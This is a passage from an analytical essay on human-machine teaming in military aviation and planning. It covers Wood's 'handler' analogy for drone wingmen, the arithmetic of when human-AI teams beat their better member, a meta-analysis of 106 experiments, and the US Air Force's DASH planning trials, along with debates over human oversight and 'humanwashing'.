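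The manual could state these thresholds as rules that pilots can remember, such as "near friendly aircraft, cancel first". A reliable value of *q* would be harder to find. Testers can count how often surprising actions turn out to be faults, but an enemy will try to create conditions that the tests left out. In some cases, a good display would help more than a number. If the drone showed its intended path and the boundary it was using, the pilot could see at once that it had the wrong boundary. This would serve coactive design's requirement that each side be able to predict the other.

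### Pilots as handlers

The philosopher Nathan Wood develops the same comparison in detail in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026). Wood argues that people who work with autonomous and opaque systems in areas such as war and medicine should see themselves as handlers rather than users, like a soldier with a military dog. The word "user" suggests a predictable tool like a hammer. Even a well-trained dog may do something its handler did not want, and the handler has to plan for that.

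Wood prefers this to two other comparisons from military writing. One likens autonomous weapons to child soldiers, which he thinks exaggerates how unpredictable the weapons are and brings in unrelated moral problems. The other likens a human-machine team to a centaur. He accepts that this image has been useful, but thinks it presents the machine as an extension of the person and so hides that the machine may do things the person never intended.

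The strongest part of Wood's proposal is his argument that people can trust a system without understanding its internal workings, provided they are familiar with its behaviour. Owners, for example, often trust a dog more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why dogs behave as they do. Wood therefore wants handlers to be present while engineers train the software, see the data and the mistakes, try to trick or break the system themselves, and help investigate failures. The U.S. Air Force already does some of this. Its *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes an exercise in which operators worked with testers on the YFQ-44A to develop tactics early.

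Wood also thinks that the handler of an AI system should be responsible for using it, just as a dog's handler is responsible for the decision to take off the muzzle. An officer may order a strike, but the handler has to judge whether the system can carry it out lawfully in those conditions, and stop it if it can't.

Holding a pilot responsible as a drone's "handler" is fair only if the pilot could have foreseen the danger and was free to refuse. A pilot who has seen a drone fail to stay within boundaries in training, and still sends it to patrol near airliners, is plainly responsible for what follows. If a supplier changed the software the night before and told nobody, most of the blame belongs to the supplier and to whoever accepted the change. Without that distinction, the term "handler" could be used to blame pilots for other people's mistakes.

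Wood discusses several ways in which machines differ from dogs:

- One dog's mistake stays with that dog, but the same faulty software can fail on every aircraft that runs it.
- Dogs err because of fear or excitement. Software errs because of bad code, bad or poisoned training data, or enemy jamming, so handlers have to look for different warning signs.
- A dog can be sincere with its handler, and it is unclear how a machine could be.
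- Armies want drones that they can afford to lose, and a bond like the one with a dog could make people reluctant to lose them.

The last danger exists even with simple machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. He suggests pairing the handler with the software instead of the aircraft, so that the "partner" survives the loss of the drone.

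Wood nevertheless wants handlers to see AI systems as collaborators, whether or not they really are agents. This seems unnecessary, because pilots can learn how a machine tends to behave, and expect surprises from it, while still thinking of it as a machine. Encouraging them to see it as a collaborator adds to the attachment that Wood wants to avoid.

Wood and the test pilot also disagree about intuition. Wood thinks long familiarity gives handlers reliable "gut feelings", which are useful when there is no time to study an explanation. The test pilot suspects mathematics may be more useful, because what feels easy to a person can be hard for the software. Each is probably right about a different kind of failure. A pilot who sees a drone misjudge boundaries every week will learn to anticipate it. But nobody can develop a feeling for a fault that appears once in 10,000 flights, so pilots need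 test results from the whole fleet for faults that rare.

### Handler, co-pilot or autopilot?

Comparing a drone to an autopilot, a human co-pilot or an animal suggests different responses when it turns unexpectedly. A pilot would disconnect an autopilot but ask a co-pilot why, and the co-pilot can explain or point out that the pilot's plan is wrong. An animal's handler knows roughly how it behaves, watches for signs of trouble and calls it back if the risk is too high.

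Current CCAs are closest to the third. They have more freedom than an autopilot in how they carry out an order, but current US plans do not give them a co-pilot's duty to challenge the person who gave it. The term "wingman" is also misleading, because a human wingman warns the leader about mistakes. A drone could do part of this, for example by reporting that an ordered route passes within range of a radar that the pilot has not seen.

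The handler comparison fits less well over time, because a dog's behaviour changes little from day to day, whereas the Air Force has designed its programme so that it can quickly update a drone's software or replace it with another company's. Each change could make a pilot's familiarity with the drone out of date, yet the pilot might feel just as confident. Planned savings add to the problem, as Air Force officials have said that crews could train with CCAs virtually so that the real aircraft fly less. Simulators may be good enough if they run the same software as the drone, but pilots would need to practise again after each significant update, particularly on tasks where the drone's behaviour had changed.

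## Whether AI should extend human capability or replace it

Supporters of drone wingmen often say that AI should extend what people can do instead of replacing them. Researchers can measure whether people and machines do better together than either does alone. But the claim also involves who should answer for a machine's mistakes and which abilities people should keep, and researchers cannot settle those questions with performance figures alone.

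### Where the argument comes from

In 1960 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as finding data and plotting graphs. He proposed that people should set the goals, ask the questions and judge the answers, while computers did the routine work.

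Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, developed a similar idea in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He treated a person and their language, tools, methods and training as a single system whose capability should be measured as a whole. To show the effect of the tool, he fastened a pencil to a brick and measured how much this slowed his writing.

Licklider expected the human-machine partnership to be temporary, because he thought machines might eventually outdo people at most kinds of thinking. He said it could last 10 years or 500.

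The Pentagon adopted the idea in its Third Offset, a strategy from the mid-2010s for using technology to stay ahead of rival powers. Massie (2016), in *Autonomy and the Future Force*, describes its five building blocks:

- learning systems that defend networks against attacks too fast for people
- software that finds patterns and suggests plans to commanders
- equipment that assists people at work, including wearable devices
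- crewed and uncrewed machines that fight together
- autonomous weapons

The first and last of these mostly replace people, so the strategy was never purely about extending them.

Macak and Jensen (2017) note that the strategy presented several of these ideas as forms of a *centaur*, the mythical creature that is half human and half horse. The modern use of the image comes from chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted games in which people played with a computer's help, and for some years a good team could beat a computer playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner seems to add very little. The years when teams had the advantage are what Licklider's interim would look like in one narrow field.

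The argument for extending human capability usually combines three claims: that human-machine teams perform better, that people must stay responsible, and that human skill is worth keeping. Any of them could be true without the others. A hospital might want a doctor to sign every diagnosis so that someone is responsible for it, even if the doctors made the diagnoses slightly less accurate. An airline could keep its pilots' skills fresh in a simulator while computers flew every real flight.

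### When does a team beat its better member?

*Complementarity* means that a team does better than either the person or the machine alone. Suppose an operator labels aircraft as friendly or hostile and is right 80% of the time, while a machine is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the operator is no more likely to mislabel an aircraft that the machine mislabels than any other aircraft.

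| Operator alone | Machine alone | Share of cases | When the team is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% | Always |
| Wrong | Right | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% | If the operator accepts the advice |
| Right | Wrong | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% | If the operator rejects the advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% | Never, because they agree on the wrong answer |

If *a* is again the share of correct advice accepted in disagreements and *b* the share of wrong advice rejected, then

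team accuracy = 0.72 + 0.18*a* + 0.08*b*

With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5, the team is right 90.4% of the time, slightly more often than the machine alone. If *a* falls to 0.7, the team is right 88.6% of the time, less often than the machine alone. If the operator caught every one of the machine's errors but also rejected half of its correct advice, the team would be right 89% of the time, still less often than the machine alone.

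The second table keeps the operator at 80% and *b* at 0.5, but changes the machine.

| Machine's accuracy | Highest possible team accuracy | Correct advice the operator must accept for the team to beat its better member |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% | More than 86% |
| 80% | 96% | More than 50% |
| 90% | 98% | More than 78% |
| 99% | 99.8% | More than 98% |

A human-machine team can most easily outperform both the human and the machine working alone when the two are about equally good. If the machine is 99% accurate, the operator can raise accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points and can easily lower it by more.

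In practice, the operator's and the machine's errors are rarely independent. If fog hides the same aircraft from both, they will be wrong together more often and the team's highest possible score will fall. If the operator were wrong in every case that a machine scoring 90% got wrong, the team could never score above 90%.

Designers can try to reduce this overlap. *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff, 2024) gives the example of software that looks for hidden bombs. The easiest bombs to train it on are the badly camouflaged ones, which soldiers find anyway. Suppose soldiers find 70 out of 100 bombs. One detector finds 80, including 15 of the 30 that the soldiers miss, and another finds only 25, all of them among those 30. The team finds 85 bombs with the first detector and 95 with the second, although the second looks far worse when tested alone. This invented example leaves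 out false alarms, but it supports Ryseff's advice that armies should judge such software by what it adds to the team.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

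| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, for tasks that meant choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, for tasks that meant creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
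| Same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone. A company that compared staff using a new system only with staff working unaided would usually see an improvement, but could miss cases where the software alone would have done better.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show how the relative ability of people and AI affects the team's accuracy. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the team with 69%. People identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the team with 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

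This may be true, but the arithmetic would produce much of the pattern anyway. Suppose an operator is right 80% of the time, with *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.5. With a machine that is also right 80% of the time, the team is right 83.2% of the time, which is better than either alone. With a 90% machine, the team is right 88.6% of the time, which is worse than the machine alone. The operator judges advice equally well in both cases, but the better machine makes fewer errors for the operator to catch and gives more correct advice for the operator to wrongly reject.

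In the same example, the better machine raised the team's accuracy by more than five points, which counters the inference Wilson and colleagues draw from the meta-analysis that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. With the better machine, however, there was no longer a case for having the operator make the final decision.

Almost all of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular system. The gain on creative tasks is uncertain because it is based on only 34 results, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. There were signs that journals favoured studies in which AI helped people, so +0.64 may be too high.

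In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after the AI had offered advice, so the meta-analysis is mostly a test of the advisory co-pilot. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving each partner the parts it did best. Their average effect was +0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to +0.87, which is too wide to conclude much from. The meta-analysis also left out tasks that neither partner could do alone, where the case for extending human capability may be strongest.

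Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference on average. Ryseff argues that explanations make people defer more without making them more accurate, because an explanation describes how the AI reached its answer, not how to reach the right one. He adds that someone who already knows how to find the answer does not need the explanation. This overlooks explanations that point to evidence the person can check, since checking that evidence is often much easier than finding the answer.

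Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it can make sense to keep people involved if they prevent rare but very costly errors. Suppose a machine makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, of which 19 cost £1,000 each and one costs £1 million. With a person checking the same decisions, the team makes 40 errors that cost £1,000 each. The team makes twice as many errors, but they cost £40,000 in total instead of £1,019,000.

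### Newer systems

The experiments in the meta-analysis appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and AI has improved a lot since then. If people still make the final decisions and judge advice no better than before, AI alone should now outperform human-AI teams on more tasks. A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues fits this prediction. Fifty American doctors worked through written cases, and those who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The trial was small and used written cases, so it does not show how real patients would fare.

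Better evidence on military teams is scarce. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, present AI as an adaptive teammate rather than a replacement, and simulate an officer and an AI system weighing a strike against the harm to civilians. In the simulation, both partners learn for about half an hour, then trust collapses because the situation is so uncertain. No real officer took part, and the collapse results from the researchers' assumptions. They chose the starting values, such as 0.50 for human expertise and 0.40 for AI competence, and made military advantage depend partly on how much authority the AI had. They also cite an experiment with people and search-and-rescue robots in which training helped people understand their robot partner but did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

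### The US Air Force's planning experiments

Since 2025 the US Air Force has run a series of experiments called DASH, in which software companies build AI tools for officers who plan air operations. Most of the published results come from the Air Force itself. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) covers the first experiment, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* covers the second, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) covers the third. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes a larger follow-up called MASH.

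| Experiment | Task | Speed and quantity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible and allowed | Teams with the tools decided seven times faster | Machine errors "on par with human error" |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | The tools answered in under ten seconds, with 30 times more options than people | Software about as accurate as people |
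| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write a full plan of action | Under one minute for AI, about 19 minutes for people | 97% of the best tool's plans were workable, against 48% of people's |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | One officer reported five or six taskings in the time that one used to take | Analysis still under way |

The officers in DASH 1 always worked without the tools first, so practice may explain some of their gain in speed, but it is very unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain.

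The quality of the plans is harder to judge. Breaking Defense reported that, according to a general involved in DASH 2, AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds while people needed 16 minutes for three. He also admitted that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Checking all ten plans at 90 seconds each would take an officer 15 minutes, which is most of the time saved. The officer could avoid this only by stopping at the first good plan or skipping the checks.

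The official account of DASH 3 does not fully explain the figures of 97% and 48%. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave more detail in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the officers problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting warship, and put them under time pressure. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which people forgot or misremembered. The company behind the best tool had reworked all the spreadsheets and text beforehand so that its software could read them. The figures therefore compare the best of several well-prepared machines with the ordinary performance of people in an unfamiliar job.

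In 2016 Massie predicted that people would keep their advantage in new and unpredictable situations. In DASH 3 the machines handled a new situation better than people did, but it was new only to the people, because the briefing contained the facts that the software needed. An enemy who does something that no briefing mentions would be a fairer test of the prediction.

Writing a plan is only one of 13 steps that the Air Force lists between starting a plan and carrying it out. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time and nobody corrected its errors, it would get all 13 right only about 67% of the time (0.97¹³). Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for use or able to replace human planners.

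None of the published accounts reports how good the plans were when officers and tools worked together. The organisers of DASH 2 compared people alone with people using AI, but the accuracy figure they released compares people against the software. Without a score for the teams, outsiders cannot tell whether officers improved the machine's plans, left them unchanged or made them worse. One lieutenant in DASH 3 called some of the AI's output "80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that she improved it. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, on an event reported in September 2026, mentions workload data but gives no accuracy results.

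The meta-analysis is a reason to want this figure. Human-AI teams have tended to do well at creative tasks, such as writing a plan, but worse than the better partner alone at decisions, such as choosing between ten finished plans. An officer who edits one AI draft may therefore add more than an officer who picks from a long list, although the Air Force mostly advertises how many plans the AI can produce.

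### Machines that direct people

In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) argue that future military teams will probably have AI supervising or commanding people. Such a team would resemble a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body, the reverse of a centaur. According to Monash University's *Cyborg soldiers of the future*, they reason that AI is getting better at the thinking involved in war faster than robots are at replacing the human body. Software can already compare thousands of routes, but a robot still struggles to climb through a window and search a house. An army that gave each job to whichever does it better would have software plan the route and people search the house.

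The usual argument for extending human capability could also justify replacing it. Licklider wanted to give machines the routine work and leave judgement to people, because that suited the abilities of each in 1960. If those abilities change, the same reasoning could put the machine in charge. In DASH 3, the best tool wrote better plans than the officers did, which gives this idea some support.

The usual reply, which Ryseff gives, is that people must remain the dominant partner because a machine can work out that an enemy can be defeated, but not which enemies should be defeated or why. He gives little evidence for his prediction that AI will *never* understand such things. His argument is stronger if it is about authority. A government decides whether to fight because its citizens can hold it to account, and better planning software would not change that.

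But the reply does not rule out minotaur teams, in which software directs humans, at lower levels of command. A human general could remain in command by setting the war's aims and limits, while software told each platoon where to go. Taxi drivers already work like this when an app assigns their passengers. A driver who refuses a trip loses a fare, but a soldier may be court-martialled for refusing an order or prosecuted for obeying an unlawful one. An army that used software in this way would have to give soldiers enough information to recognise an unlawful order, and a human officer to whom they could object.

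Massie had accepted part of this long before. He compared some machines to an explosives-sniffing dog, which leads its human partner, and wrote that people in such teams must be prepared to follow as well as lead.

### The argument from speed

Some attacks leave no time for a person to decide. Massie's examples are cyber weapons, which may act too fast for a person to respond, and air defences that guard a cleared area on their own. An army that insists on human approval in such cases may lose to one that does not. Ryseff worries that badly designed human-machine teams would force the United States to choose between letting AI act without oversight and giving an advantage to opponents with fewer scruples.

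The argument for replacing people to gain speed is convincing for a missile that arrives in 20 seconds. It is weaker when the human decision is not the main source of delay. If officers take 19 minutes to plan a strike and the aircraft then need an hour to reach the target, the whole operation takes 79 minutes. Cutting the planning to one minute saves 18 minutes, or 23%, and adding a careful five-minute human check would still save 13. The delay from the check matters more if the enemy moves every few minutes, because a plan can then be out of date before anyone approves it.

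Speed is also a reason for people to exercise judgement in advance, as Directive 3000.09 allows. They remain responsible for the system's use, but the claim that a human-machine team performs better at the moment of firing no longer applies.

### When a required human adds risk

Kahn gives the F/A-18's catapult launch as an example of when human control is undesirable. She adds that requiring control in such cases can overload someone who is already under stress, and so cause the accidents it was meant to prevent. She thinks someone can still be held responsible when humans give up control. Armed forces already decide who is responsible when a ship runs aground, and she expects them to make similar rules for autonomous systems.

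The formula supports her argument where the machine is much more accurate than the person. An operator who is right 80% of the time, working with a machine that is right 99% of the time, must accept at least 98% of its correct advice for the pair to be as accurate as the machine alone, which few people could manage.

The best reply is that a catapult launch is an unusually easy case. The Navy has launched aircraft thousands of times under similar conditions, and anyone can see whether one took off safely. Nobody has a comparable record for software that selects bombing targets, whose errors may never be discovered. Until a buyer knows how often the machine is wrong, it is worth accepting some more errors of familiar kinds to keep a person who might catch an unexpected kind.

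Anyone expected to take over from an automated system must have kept the skill to do the job, so Massie warns that automation may save less on staff than its buyers expect. Training people to take over is worth the money if they would have the time and the means to do so. Officers who lose their network during a campaign can still plan by hand, though more slowly. A pilot on a catapult has only about two seconds, so the skill of steering through the launch may not be worth keeping.

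### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues use the word *humanwashing* for claims that a "human in the loop" makes a system safe when nobody has shown that the human has any effect. They compare it to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how good their products are for the environment.

The law can give organisations a reason to add a human who merely approves the software's decisions. Some rights to information and explanation under EU data protection law cover only decisions based "solely on automated processing". A bank that lets software refuse a loan has to respect those rights, but a bank that has an employee approve each refusal may not, even if the employee never overturns one. Wilson and colleagues also cite the researcher Ben Green, who argues that rules requiring human oversight can make flawed government software look legitimate and let agencies avoid blame for the harm it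 does.

A defender of human oversight could answer that a person may be useful without improving accuracy. For example, a bank employee can listen to a customer who has been refused a loan, explain the reasons and correct a wrong address. This is a good answer if the employee has the time and authority to do this and the bank describes the role honestly. A bank cannot use it to defend a claim that its staff catch the software's errors if it has never counted how many they catch.

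Evidence can rebut the charge because it is aimed at claims. Wilson and colleagues would ask who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening makes any difference. They propose surveying how often people overrule the software and observing them at work over long periods. A buyer would also need to know how often people were right to overrule it, as with refusal rates in targeting.

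By this standard, the Air Force has yet to support Ohlund's claim that the tools would improve decisions "while still allowing humans to make the final decisions on the battlefield". The officers in DASH clearly contributed, since they worked with the developers and criticised the tools. To show what their final decisions add, the Air Force could have the same judges score three sets of plans without knowing which was which: those written by officers, those written by the software, and software plans that officers had approved or changed.
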